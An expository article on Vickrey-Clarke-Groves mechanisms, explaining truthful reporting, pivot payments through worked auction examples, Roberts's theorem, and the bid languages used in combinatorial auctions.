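# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms: truthful reporting, efficiency, and the problems of running them with restricted bid languages

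## The problem: choosing an outcome when only the participants know its value

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure a group uses to choose one of several outcomes and decide who pays what. The organiser asks each participant how much money every possible outcome is worth to them, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. It is named after three economists who published the underlying ideas separately, in 1961, 1971 and 1973. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that looks for rules that will produce a desired result when each person pursues their own interest.

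Economists admire the VCG mechanism because no participant can gain by lying and the group gets the outcome with the greatest total value. Both properties depend on participants being able to report whatever values they have. In a sale of thirty different items, a bidder might want any of more than a billion packages, and nobody will write down a price for each. It is harder to determine how far each property still holds when the organiser accepts only a limited set of bids, and the question matters in practice.

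### Outcomes, values and money

Suppose three university departments share a hall for one evening and must choose between a lecture and a concert. The lecture is worth £2,000 to the first department, £3,000 to the second and nothing to the third. The concert is worth £7,000 to the third and nothing to the other two. A participant's valuation is the function that gives, in money, what each possible outcome is worth to that participant. Only the department itself knows its valuation, and what it would learn from the others' valuations would not change its own. (A bidder for an oil field, who would revise their estimate on seeing a rival's survey, falls outside this model.)

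The standard treatment, which Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, sets out for readers new to economics, adds payments in the simplest possible way. A participant with valuation *v* who pays *p* when the group chooses outcome *a* has utility

*u* = *v*(*a*) − *p*.

Economists call utility of this form quasilinear. It assumes that a pound matters equally to a participant whichever outcome occurs and however much they have already spent, and that there is no limit on what they can pay. It therefore does not describe someone who values a licence at £10 million but can raise only £6 million.

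Welfare is the sum of all participants' values for an outcome, and an outcome that maximises it is efficient. Payments don't affect welfare, because they only move money between the participants and the organiser. In the example, the concert is efficient, with welfare of £7,000 against £5,000 for the lecture, although a majority would vote for the lecture. An efficient outcome may be unfair, because a wealthy department that can pay more for what it enjoys has more weight in the sum.

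Money also avoids a limitation of voting rules. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies when participants submit only rankings, any ranking is possible, and there are at least three outcomes, each of which can win. It shows that the only rule nobody can manipulate is then dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite. Nisan uses payments to obtain rules that are neither manipulable nor dictatorial.

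### Why asking is not enough

If the organiser of the hall asks for values and charges nothing, the first department has an incentive to report £20,000 for the lecture. The third can respond by reporting £100,000 for the concert. The reports then reflect how much each department is willing to exaggerate, and the organiser learns nothing about the events' value.

Charging people what they report gives them a reason to understate their values instead of exaggerating them. In a sale of a single item where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 gains nothing by winning. They should bid less, but how much less depends on their rivals. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* works out a simple case in which each of *N* bidders draws a value uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their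 value, which is half against one rival and nine tenths against nine. The bidder with the highest value still wins, because everyone lowers their bid by the same proportion. But if bidders differ in what the others expect of them, they lower their bids by different proportions, and the item can go to someone who values it less. Bidders also have to spend effort guessing each other's bids, which does nothing to improve the allocation.

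People are tempted to understate how much they value a public good, such as a bridge or a drainage scheme that everyone will use, because they expect to pay a larger share of the bill if they admit to wanting it. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that it is in each person's selfish interest "to give false signals" about such goods. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, economists before 1970 generally believed that this incentive made an efficient supply of public goods impossible.

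### The second-price auction

For a single item, a small change fixes the problem. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example in which the winner bids 10, the best losing bid is 8, and the winner pays 8.

A bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but the best rival bid sets the price. If a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 8, any bid above 8 wins at a price of 8, for a gain of 2. Bidding 9 or 50 therefore does no better than bidding 10, and bidding below 8 loses the item. If the best rival bid is 12, a bid of 10 loses and the bidder pays nothing. They could win only by bidding above 12, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to them. Bidding their exact value is the only way to be sure of winning whenever the price is below that value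 and losing whenever it is above.

The argument doesn't require bidders to guess what their rivals will do. Vickrey counted this among the method's main advantages, since each bidder need only consider what the item is worth to them. But the argument fails if the rule changes even slightly. If the winner paid the third-highest bid, a bidder would want to bid somewhat above their value, in order to win when the second-highest bid exceeds that value but the third-highest does not. How far above would again depend on what the others bid.

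Stamp dealers found the rule long before economists did. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, traced it to an 1893 mail sale by Wainwright & Lewis in Massachusetts. In 1897 the New York dealer William P. Brown told customers that if they bid $10 and the next-highest bid was $2, they would get the lot for $2.10. The dealers were imitating the ordinary ascending auction, where bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out.

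In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well for the bidder as any other bid, whatever the other participants bid. A mechanism is called truthful, or in economists' older term incentive-compatible, if reporting one's true valuation is always a dominant strategy.

A weaker guarantee is an ex post equilibrium, a set of strategies that nobody regrets once all valuations are known, provided the others followed theirs. Suppose everyone in an open auction raises the price in small steps and stops at their own value. A bidder with value 10 who beats a rival with value 9 pays about 9 and could not have done better. But if the rival would have dropped out at an opening bid of 6 and otherwise bid up to 9, the bidder should have opened at 6. Small steps are therefore best against rivals who also follow the strategy, but not against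 every possible rival. Nisan shows that if the rules forbid every action that nobody takes in the equilibrium, the same strategies become dominant.

Individual rationality is the separate requirement that a truthful participant never end up worse off than if they had stayed out. The second-price auction meets it because losers pay nothing and a truthful winner never pays more than their value. If every bidder must also pay a fee of 3, truthful bidding is still the best way to bid, but a winner who would have gained 2 without the fee now loses 1 and would have done better by staying out.

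### Several items at once

In a combinatorial auction, the seller offers several items together and accepts bids on bundles, which are sets of items that go to one bidder. For example, a government might sell two radio licences, A and B, and take bids on A, on B and on the pair.

Bundles are necessary because the value of one item can depend on having another. Ausubel and Milgrom use the example of a bidder who will pay up to $2 billion for licences A and B together and nothing for either alone. The licences are complements for this bidder, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. At $0.9 billion each, the bidder buys both. If the price of A rises to $1.2 billion, the pair costs $2.1 billion and the bidder drops both, even though B's price has not changed. A bidder who values each licence at $1 billion regardless of the other would drop only A after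 the same rise. The licences are substitutes for this second bidder, meaning that a price rise on one never lowers the demand for the other. Many of the problems with VCG auctions in practice arise when some bidder sees the items as complements.

### The revelation principle and its hidden premise

Participants need not report their valuations. They could instead haggle, shout prices or vote in rounds. The revelation principle lets a designer looking for the best rules consider only direct mechanisms, in which participants simply report their valuations, because a direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other mechanism with truth-telling as an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard published the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson and several others extended it over the following years.

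The proof starts with an equilibrium of any mechanism, in which a participant with valuation *v* sends the message *m*(*v*). A new mechanism has participants report their valuations to the organiser, who works out the message *m* for each report and applies the old rules to those messages. If a participant with valuation *v* could gain by reporting a false *v*′, they could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending *m*(*v*′) instead of *m*(*v*), which contradicts the assumption that the old behaviour was an equilibrium.

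The pay-your-bid auction with two bidders is an example of this construction. In equilibrium both bid half their value, so the organiser can instead ask for their values, give the item to the bidder who reports the higher one, and charge half of that report. A bidder with value 0.8 who reports truthfully beats a rival with value 0.6 and pays 0.4, as in the original auction. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium here but not a dominant strategy, because bidding half one's value was only an equilibrium in the original auction. Nisan shows that when the original mechanism has dominant strategies, the construction produces a mechanism in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

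A mechanism with a truthful equilibrium can also have bad ones. In a second-price auction, suppose a bidder who values the item at 10 bids 100 and a rival who values it at 12 bids 0. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, yet the item goes to the bidder who values it less. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) shows that a designer loses nothing in any environment by considering only truthful direct mechanisms if and only if the designer judges every mechanism by its best equilibrium.

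For anyone running an auction, the more important premise is that participants can report their full valuations. A valuation for one item is a single number, but a valuation for twenty items includes a value for each of 1,048,575 bundles, far more than any practical bid form will have room for.

Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2011), in *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, studied the extreme case, a single-item auction in which each bidder may send only a fixed number of bits. With one bit, a bidder can report only "high" or "low", so bidders with values of 0.7 and 0.9 may have to send the same message. In the best such auctions, bidders report the interval in which their value lies, and the loss compared with an unrestricted auction is mild. This result does not automatically extend to bundles, because a single number is especially easy to round.

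*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) includes the effort of computing and sending a message in a player's utility, and shows that truthful reporting stops being an equilibrium when the full report takes too much effort to send. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) observes that the revelation principle need not hold when the designer may elicit only limited information. If participants answer questions one after another, their incentives can change even under a rule that rewards honesty when everyone reports at once. An organiser who restricts the bids therefore cannot cite the revelation principle as a reason to expect truthful ones, and has to examine the restricted mechanism itself.

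### Three papers

In 1961, Vickrey considered a proposal by the economist Abba Lerner for a state agency that might correct markets with too few traders. The agency would need honest supply and demand curves from people with a motive to distort them. Vickrey proposed paying a seller, for each successive unit, the price that would have prevailed had that seller stopped at that unit. Misreporting would then change the quantity the seller had to deliver and could only reduce their profit. The agency would pay out more than it took in, and Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify running the scheme in full. The same paper later presents the second-price auction as the case of one indivisible item.

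*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) deals with goods that everyone shares. Society first assigns each person a share of the cost, and each person then reports how much they would pay for successive amounts of the good. Each person's bill has a fixed part, which depends on the amount the group would have chosen without their report, and a variable part, which charges them for the change their report causes. For each extra unit, they pay its cost minus what the others said they would pay. People can't change their own fixed part, so they do best by reporting their true demand.

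*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) models a conglomerate whose head allocates resources based on reports from the managers of its subunits. Each manager receives their own subunit's profit plus the profit that the head expects the other subunits to make, minus a constant. A manager's income then rises and falls with the expected profit of the whole firm, so the manager gains nothing by misleading the head. Groves proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each manager if the others act as they should. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Clarke and Groves jointly with the stronger result that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy when utility is quasilinear, and notes that the basic intuition was already in Vickrey's paper.

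## Computing the outcome and the payments, and why truth is the best report

The VCG mechanism extends the second-price auction to any set of outcomes. Each participant's report helps determine the outcome, but the price they pay for that outcome depends only on the others' reports. The organiser proceeds as follows.

1. Each participant *i* submits a report *b*ᵢ, which gives a value for every possible outcome.
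2. The organiser finds the outcome *x*∗ with the highest total reported value.
3. Participant *i* pays *p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(*b*₋ᵢ) − *R*ᵢ(*x*∗).

In the payment formula, *b*₋ᵢ stands for the reports of everyone except *i*, and *R*ᵢ(*x*) is the sum of the values those people reported for outcome *x*. The organiser may use any formula for *h*ᵢ that does not depend on *i*'s own report. Every such formula gives a truthful mechanism, and economists call these mechanisms the Groves family.

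When people speak of "the" VCG mechanism, they usually mean the member of this family with the pivot payment. It sets *h*ᵢ to the best total the others could have had without participant *i*:

*p*ᵢ = (the highest value of *R*ᵢ(*x*) over all outcomes *x*) − *R*ᵢ(*x*∗).

Each participant thus pays for the loss they cause the others. In the shared hall example, the third department's concert displaces a lecture worth £5,000 to the other two, so the third department pays £5,000. Neither of the other departments changes the result, so they pay nothing. When a single item is sold, the runner-up would have won it if the winner had not taken part, so the pivot payment is the second-highest bid. When the units are identical and no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before, a bidder who wins two units pays the sum of the two highest losing bids from other bidders. In Ausubel and Milgrom's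 example, those bids are 12 and 11, so the bidder pays 23.

A pivot payment is never negative, because the others cannot get more at *x*∗ than at their own best outcome. It also satisfies individual rationality whenever every outcome is worth at least zero to the participant, since adding that participant cannot lower the best available total.

### An auction with three bidders

Suppose a seller offers two items, A and B, to three bidders with the following values.

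| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Bidder 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The items are substitutes for bidders 1 and 2 and complements for bidder 3.

If everyone reports truthfully, the best outcome gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 6 + 5 = 11. Swapping the items between them yields 9. Selling the pair to a single bidder yields 9, 8 or 10, depending on the bidder.

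To work out what bidder 1 owes, the organiser removes bidder 1 and solves the problem again. The best outcome then gives both items to bidder 3, for a total value of 10. With bidder 1 present, bidders 2 and 3 get a total value of 5, all of it bidder 2's value for B. Bidder 1 therefore pays 10 − 5 = 5. The same calculation gives the other payments.

| | Wins | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total at the chosen outcome | Pays | Gains |
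|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | A | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bidder 2 | B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | nothing | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue is 9, although bidder 3 offered 10 for the pair. The organiser solves three optimisation problems, one for the outcome and one for each winner. Losers need no separate calculation, because removing a bidder who gets nothing leaves the best total unchanged.

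*Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information* (Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm, 2023) describes the pivot payment as a bid minus a discount equal to the amount the bidder's presence adds to the best total. Bidder 1 raises the best total from 10 to 11, so they pay 5, which is their bid of 6 minus a discount of 1. Bidders sometimes find this easier to check against their own bill.

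The simplest member of the Groves family sets every *h*ᵢ to zero. The payments are then negative, and the seller pays 5 to bidder 1, 6 to bidder 2 and 11 to bidder 3. Each bidder ends up with 11, which is the total welfare. The bidders have the same reasons to be honest as under the pivot payment, but the seller gives away both items and 22 in cash.

### Two false reports

Bidder 1 gains 1 by reporting truthfully. If they reported a value of 4 for A instead of 6 to try to lower their price, the reported total for splitting the items would be 9, so bidder 3 would win the pair with 10 and bidder 1 would gain nothing. A smaller understatement, such as reporting 5.5, would change neither the outcome nor bidder 1's price of 5, which is calculated only from the other two bidders' reports.

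Suppose bidder 1 exaggerates and reports 12 for the pair. They win both items, the others get nothing, and bidder 1 pays 10 − 0 = 10. The pair is worth only 9 to them, so they lose 1, whereas a truthful report would have gained them 1.

In both cases bidder 1's loss from lying equals the fall in welfare, measured at true values. The understatement reduces welfare from 11 to 10 and bidder 1's gain from 1 to 0. The exaggeration reduces welfare from 11 to 9 and bidder 1's gain from 1 to −1. *Sequential mechanism design* (Apt and Estévez-Fernández, 2007) proves that this holds for every Groves mechanism. A misreport that leaves the outcome unchanged leaves the bidder's payoff unchanged, and one that lowers the total of the bidder's true value and the others' reported values makes the bidder strictly worse off.

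When bidders report one after another, the later ones can sometimes tell which misreports would be harmless, which they cannot do when everyone reports simultaneously. Apt and Estévez-Fernández show that truth-telling may be only one of several dominant strategies in the sequential case. A public-spirited bidder could choose among these to reduce what the others pay.

### The proof

A participant *i* has true valuation *v*ᵢ. The others have submitted reports, honest or not, and *i*'s report leads to outcome *x*.

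1. The participant's utility is *v*ᵢ(*x*) − *p*ᵢ.
2. Substituting the payment formula turns this into *v*ᵢ(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*) − *h*ᵢ(*b*₋ᵢ).
3. Participant *i* cannot affect *h*ᵢ(*b*₋ᵢ). They therefore want the outcome with the highest value of *v*ᵢ(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*), which is total welfare computed with their true value and the others' reports.
4. The organiser chooses the outcome with the highest value of *b*ᵢ(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*). If the participant reports *b*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ, the organiser maximises exactly what the participant wants maximised.
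5. No other report can lead to an outcome that the participant prefers, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

If everyone reports truthfully, *R*ᵢ equals the others' real welfare and the chosen outcome is efficient. If the others lie, truthful reporting is still best for participant *i*, but the outcome may not be efficient.

The first step assumes quasilinear utility, so it does not cover a bidder who cannot afford the price. It also assumes private values, meaning *v*ᵢ doesn't depend on what the other bidders know.

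A participant can report *b*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ only if the bid form accepts *v*ᵢ. Suppose the form accepted only a price for A and a price for B, and the organiser added them to value the pair. Bidder 1, who values A at 6, B at 4 and the pair at 9, could not report all three values, because entering 6 and 4 would value the pair at 10. The proof would then not show that bidder 1 should enter 6 and 4 rather than other numbers.

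The proof also assumes that the organiser finds the best outcome. If the organiser uses an approximate method, a participant may gain from a false report that leads the organiser to a better outcome.

The organiser's list can contain any outcomes, as long as the organiser fixes it before seeing the reports. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that a government can therefore limit how much radio spectrum one firm may win. A buyer can also require its suppliers' total capacity to be at least twice the size of the order.

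Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, attributes the dominant-strategy result to a 1975 paper by Groves and Martin Loeb and notes that Clarke had already proved it for valuations that vary along a single dimension.

### Favouring some bidders or outcomes

An organiser may not want to count everyone's money equally. Balcan and colleagues mention a seller who wants to favour small or minority-owned businesses, and one who would rather keep some items than sell them cheaply. Both can use an affine maximiser, which gives each bidder a positive weight *w*ᵢ and each outcome a fixed bonus or handicap *c*(*x*). The organiser then chooses the outcome with the highest value of

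*c*(*x*) + *w*₁*b*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ(*x*).

The lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* give the matching payment rule. The organiser adds the bonus to the others' weighted values at the chosen outcome, divides the sum by *w*ᵢ, and subtracts the result from *h*ᵢ(*b*₋ᵢ). The division converts the weighted total back into participant *i*'s own money. Participant *i*'s utility is then the weighted total divided by *w*ᵢ, minus a term they cannot affect, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

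Suppose the seller gives bidder 3 a weight of 1.25 in the three-bidder auction and leaves the others at 1. Bidder 3's report of 10 for the pair now counts as 12.5 and beats the 11 from splitting the items. With the pivot version of *h*₃, bidder 3 pays 11 / 1.25 = 8.80, the report at which bidder 3 would have tied. The mechanism is still truthful, but welfare is 10 instead of 11.

A weight of zero can leave a bidder with a reason to misreport. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, consider a rule that always picks bidder 1's favourite outcome, breaking ties by choosing the one bidder 2 likes least. This rule maximises a weighted sum in which bidder 2 has zero weight, yet no payments can stop bidder 2 from misreporting. A rule with zero weights can be made truthful only if its method of breaking ties is itself truthful.

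### Roberts's theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, in one broad setting, the only deterministic rules that payments can make truthful are affine maximisers, which choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of participants' values plus a fixed term for that outcome. As Mishra and Sen (2010) state the theorem in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, it requires a finite number of outcomes, at least three. Each participant may attach any real number to each outcome, and each outcome must win for some set of reports. Mishra and Sen call the theorem the counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money, where the designer can spread the weight among the participants instead of giving it all to a dictator.

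Roberts's proof uses a property that every truthful rule must have. If the rule picks the concert, and every participant's value for the concert then rises by more than their value for any other outcome, the rule must still pick the concert. When the range of possible valuations is wide enough, only the weighted-sum rules have this property.

Marchant and Mishra note that the theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. Majority voting is a counterexample. If the only options are a lecture and a concert, nobody can gain by voting against their preference, and no payments are needed. But a majority vote counts only how many people prefer the lecture, not how much more they value it, so it does not maximise any weighted sum of values.

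The theorem doesn't cover ordinary auctions either, because it requires that bidders be able to assign any value to any outcome. In an ordinary auction, bidders care only about what they win themselves, so bidder 1 places the same value on every outcome in which they get A alone, whoever gets B. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017) observes that most problems of interest restrict valuations in a similar way, and that truthful mechanisms outside the VCG family exist for auctions of identical units.

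Mishra and Sen give an example in which bounding the values is enough to break the theorem. Two people choose among outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, and all their values lie strictly between 0 and 1. The rule normally picks the outcome with the highest total after subtracting 1.5 from *a*'s total. But if the first person prefers *c* to *b* by at least 0.5 and the second prefers *b* to *c* by at least 0.5, the rule picks *c*, even when *b* has the higher total. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, but it is not an affine maximiser.

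They also show that the theorem holds again for valuations of this kind if the rule must treat all outcomes alike, as a city planner might when choosing between an opera house, a school and a park. The only truthful rules are then those that choose the outcome with the largest weighted sum of values. An auctioneer therefore has some room to find a truthful alternative to VCG, but how much depends on the details of what bidders can value.

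### Why efficiency forces these payments

An organiser who insists on the efficient outcome has much less freedom. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that mechanisms with dominant strategies and efficient outcomes must belong to the Groves family. Their proof assumed a very large range of possible valuations, but Holmström reached the same conclusion for much smaller ranges.

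If we hold the reports of bidders 2 and 3 fixed and multiply all of bidder 1's values by a number *t* between 0 and 1, those values become 6*t*, 4*t* and 9*t*. An efficient mechanism then gives bidder 1 item A when 6*t* + 5 is more than 10, or equivalently when *t* is above 5/6, and nothing otherwise.

Let *U*(*t*) be bidder 1's utility from reporting truthfully in some efficient and truthful mechanism whose payments we don't yet know. If *t* rises slightly, whatever bidder 1 wins becomes slightly more valuable. Bidder 1 could also change their report, but the truthful report was already the best one, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on utility. This is the envelope theorem. *U* therefore grows at the same rate as the value of the items bidder 1 holds. That rate is 0 until *t* reaches 5/6 and is 6 afterwards, so *U* grows by 6 × 1/6 = 1 over the whole range.

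If a bidder who wants nothing pays nothing, then *U*(0) = 0 and *U*(1) = 1. Bidder 1 values A at 6 and gains 1, so the price must be 5. This is the pivot payment, even though we calculated it from the outcomes at each value of *t* without using a payment rule.

In general, let *v*(*x*, *t*) be a family of valuations that changes smoothly with *t*, and let *x*(*t*) be the outcome when the participant truthfully reports the valuation at *t*. Then

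*U*(1) − *U*(0) = ∫₀¹ ∂*v*/∂*t* (*x*(*t*), *t*) d*t*.

The right-hand side depends only on the outcomes. Two truthful mechanisms that always choose the same outcomes can therefore differ only in the choice of *h*ᵢ, an amount that participant *i*'s report does not affect. Ausubel and Milgrom also require that losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, which leaves only the pivot payment.

The argument requires a path from one valuation to another that passes only through valuations the participant might have. Holmström calls a set of valuations smoothly connected if such a path joins any two of its members, the values change differentiably along it, and their rate of change stays bounded at the outcomes the organiser would choose. Any convex set qualifies, because a straight line between two of its members stays inside the set. The set of all continuous valuations is convex, and so is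 the set of all concave ones.

Holmström considered this result bad news because Groves payments generally don't sum to zero, and knowing more about the shape of people's valuations will not usually solve that problem. Dobzinski and Nisan's *Multi-unit auctions* similarly concludes that a seller of identical units who wants to avoid VCG payments has to accept outcomes that are only approximately efficient.

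The seller can still choose *h*ᵢ to raise more money. Suppose the seller in the three-bidder auction knows that A is worth at least 5.5 to bidder 1. The lowest valuation consistent with that knowledge is 5.5 for A and nothing extra for B, and with it the best total would be 5.5 + 5 = 10.5. Using 10.5 for *h*₁ instead of 10 raises bidder 1's price from 5 to 5.5. Balcan and colleagues call this the weakest-type mechanism. They prove that it raises the most revenue of any efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism when the possible valuations form a convex set. However, the mechanism depends on the seller's knowledge being correct. If A were worth only 5.2 to bidder 1, an honest report would still win A, but bidder 1 would pay 5.5 and lose 0.3.

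### Valuations with gaps

When the possible valuations fall into separate groups, no path of possible valuations connects them, so the integral does not determine how payments in one group relate to payments in another. Suppose a bidder values a single item at either 0 or 10, and the best rival bid is 4. Any price from 0 to 10 is then compatible with truthful reporting and efficiency. If every value between 0 and 10 were possible, only a price of 4 would be compatible with both. At a price of 6, a bidder with value 5 would report a value below 4 to avoid winning, and at a price of 2, a bidder with value 3 would report a value above 4 to win.

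*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an example with two items, A and B. The seller knows that a bidder wants only one of them and values it at 4 or more. The bidder reports 5 for A, while rivals offer 1 for A and 3 for B. The pivot payment is 1 and the weakest-type payment is 2, but the seller could charge 4 for whichever item the bidder asks for. The item the bidder wants is always worth that price to them, and asking for the other would mean paying 4 for something useless, so honesty is still optimal and the outcome is still efficient.

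Prasad and colleagues reduce finding the highest payments to a shortest-path problem on a network when valuations fall into any number of separate groups. Each group is a point in the network, and the length of a link between two groups limits how far their payments can differ before someone in one group would pretend to belong to the other. How to calculate those lengths efficiently remains an open problem.

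Kinks in the valuations, as well as gaps, can make the payments non-unique. In one of Holmström's examples, a person's valuations have a kink exactly at the outcome the organiser will choose. The organiser can add to that person's payment a term proportional to their own report, and honesty remains optimal even though the payment no longer has the Groves form. Uniqueness also depends on the outcome rule. *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (2016) describes a set of valuations on which one truthful rule has unique payments, apart from a constant, and another does not.

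Prasad and colleagues also count fixed bid increments as a source of gaps. They cite the "click-box" bidding with which the US Federal Communications Commission tried to stop bidders in its radio licence auctions from signalling to each other through the digits of their bids. Their analysis applies if the bidders' values come in those increments. If a licence is worth $5,400 to a bidder and the boxes offer only $5,000 and $6,000, the bidder cannot report that value truthfully, and the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy no longer applies to them.

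## Choosing the language in which bids are written

Click boxes limit only the prices a bidder can enter. An organiser selling many items must also limit how bidders price bundles, because a full report on *m* items contains 2ᵐ − 1 prices. Milgrom (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design*, cites Auction 66, a US sale of 1,132 radio licences. A full report there would contain about 2¹¹³² prices, a number with 341 digits.

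A bid language is the set of reports an organiser accepts, together with a rule that turns each report into a valuation. The rule lets a short report stand for a price on every bundle. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* describes a trade-off between what bidders can express briefly and what the organiser can process. At one extreme, each bidder could submit a computer program that calculates their offer for any bundle. Bidders could then express every reasonable valuation, but Nisan sees no hope of computing a good allocation from such bids.

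The languages below all assume that getting nothing is worth zero and that an extra item never makes a bundle less valuable.

### From item prices to combinations of bids

The simplest language is the form with one price per item, which could not record bidder 1's values of 6 for A, 4 for B and 9 for the pair. It needs only *m* numbers, but bidders cannot use it to express substitutes or complements.

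An atomic bid names one bundle and a price for it. A single-minded bidder wants only one particular bundle, and so needs only one atomic bid. Bidder 3, who offers 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, is an example. Other bidders need several atomic bids, and the organiser then needs a rule for which of a bidder's bids can win together.

Under the OR rule, the organiser may accept any of a bidder's atomic bids that do not overlap, and adds up their prices. If bidder 1 submits "A for 6 OR B for 4", the organiser takes the pair to be worth 10 to bidder 1. Nisan shows that OR bids can express exactly the valuations in which two bundles with no items in common are never worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Bidder 1's valuation does not meet this condition, so bidder 1 cannot express it with OR bids.

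Under the XOR rule, the organiser may accept at most one of a bidder's atomic bids. Bidder 1 can now submit "A for 6 XOR B for 4 XOR the pair for 9". A bidder can express any valuation this way, because they can always list every bundle. *Taming the Communication and Computation Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions* (Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz, 2023) describes XOR as the standard language in combinatorial spectrum auctions.

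XOR lists can be extremely long even for simple valuations. Suppose a bidder values each of *m* items at 1, whatever else they win. The bidder needs *m* OR bids, one per item. In an XOR list, the value of a bundle is the highest price on any listed bundle inside it. A five-item bundle worth 5 must be listed separately, because putting a price of 5 on a smaller bundle inside it would overvalue the smaller bundle. The same is true of every other non-empty bundle, so with 20 items the bidder needs 1,048,575 XOR bids, compared with 20 OR bids.

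Bidders can often write shorter bids by mixing the two rules. In the OR-of-XOR language, a bidder submits several XOR lists, and the organiser may accept at most one bid from each list, as long as the accepted bundles don't overlap. Bidder 1 could submit "A for 6 XOR B for 4" as one list and "B for 3" as another. The pair is then worth 6 + 3 = 9, and B alone is worth 4, the higher of its two prices. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* studies mixtures of OR and XOR in which every atomic bid is for a single item. Such bids can express many kinds of substitutes but no complements.

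The order in which a language combines OR and XOR affects how long a bid must be. For example, a firm might be able to build its network on either of two frequency bands but not on both. Each band has ten licences, and each licence in the chosen band is worth 1. An XOR between two OR lists, one for each band, takes 20 atomic bids. In the OR-of-XOR language, the firm cannot put bids for different bands in separate lists, because the organiser could then accept both. It needs a single XOR list with an entry for every combination of licences within each band, or 2,046 in all. Nisan also gives an opposite example, in which a bidder values each item at 1 up to a fixed number of items. This bidder can write a short OR-of-XOR bid, but an XOR of OR lists may have to be exponentially long.

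Dummy items remove the need to choose between these orders. A dummy item is an imaginary, worthless item that only one bidder can bid on. If bidder 1 submits "A and *d* for 6 OR B and *d* for 4", the organiser cannot accept both bids, because both contain the dummy item *d*. Endriss (2009), in *Bidding Languages*, credits the idea to Fujishima, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. Nisan proves that a bidder can convert any mixture of OR and XOR containing *s* atomic bids into *s* OR bids with fewer than *s*² dummy items. Bidders need not see the dummy items, because software can add them once bidders mark which of their bids exclude each other.

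Some simple valuations still require very long bids. Suppose a bidder needs any 10 of 20 items and has no use for more. A bid on fewer than 10 would give value to a bundle worthless to the bidder, so each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly 10 items needs its own bid, even with dummy items.

OR bids also take more work to interpret. To find what an XOR bidder offers for a bundle, the organiser looks up the highest price among the bids that fit inside it. For an OR bidder, the organiser must find the set of non-overlapping bids inside the bundle with the highest total price. Endriss notes that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Nisan considers this acceptable because the organiser has to solve the same kind of problem anyway to allocate the items.

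### The same valuations in different languages

If the items are identical, bidders can report quantities instead of bundles. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Dobzinski and Nisan, 2014) uses *k*-minded bids, lists of *k* quantities with a price for each. The organiser takes a bidder's value for any quantity to be the highest price listed for that quantity or a smaller one. The bidder who needs 10 of 20 items now has to write only one quantity and one price.

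A demand curve is more restrictive. The bidder states a value for the first unit, then the second, and so on, and no value may be higher than the one before it. Tacchetti, Strouse and colleagues point out in *A Neural Architecture for Designing Truthful and Efficient Auctions* (2019) that the organiser can then find the best allocation by handing out units one at a time. They also use a language for bidders who want at most one item, such as a holiday in a particular week. Each bidder states a value for every item, and the organiser counts only the most valuable item that bidder receives.

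To compare lengths, suppose a seller offers ten interchangeable licences to two bidders. The first bidder values one licence at 10, a second at 9 more, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, so the licences are substitutes for this bidder. The second bidder values each licence at 1 but the full set of ten at 30, because the full set allows a national service, so the licences are complements for this bidder.

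| Language | Bidder with falling values | Bidder with a bonus for the full set |
|---|---|---|
| One price per item | impossible | impossible |
| OR | impossible | 11 bids |
| XOR | 1,023 bids | 1,023 bids |
| OR-of-XOR | at most 100 bids | 11 bids |
| OR with dummy items | at most 100 bids | 11 bids |
| *k*-minded | 10 quantities with prices | 10 quantities with prices |
| Demand curve | 10 prices | impossible |

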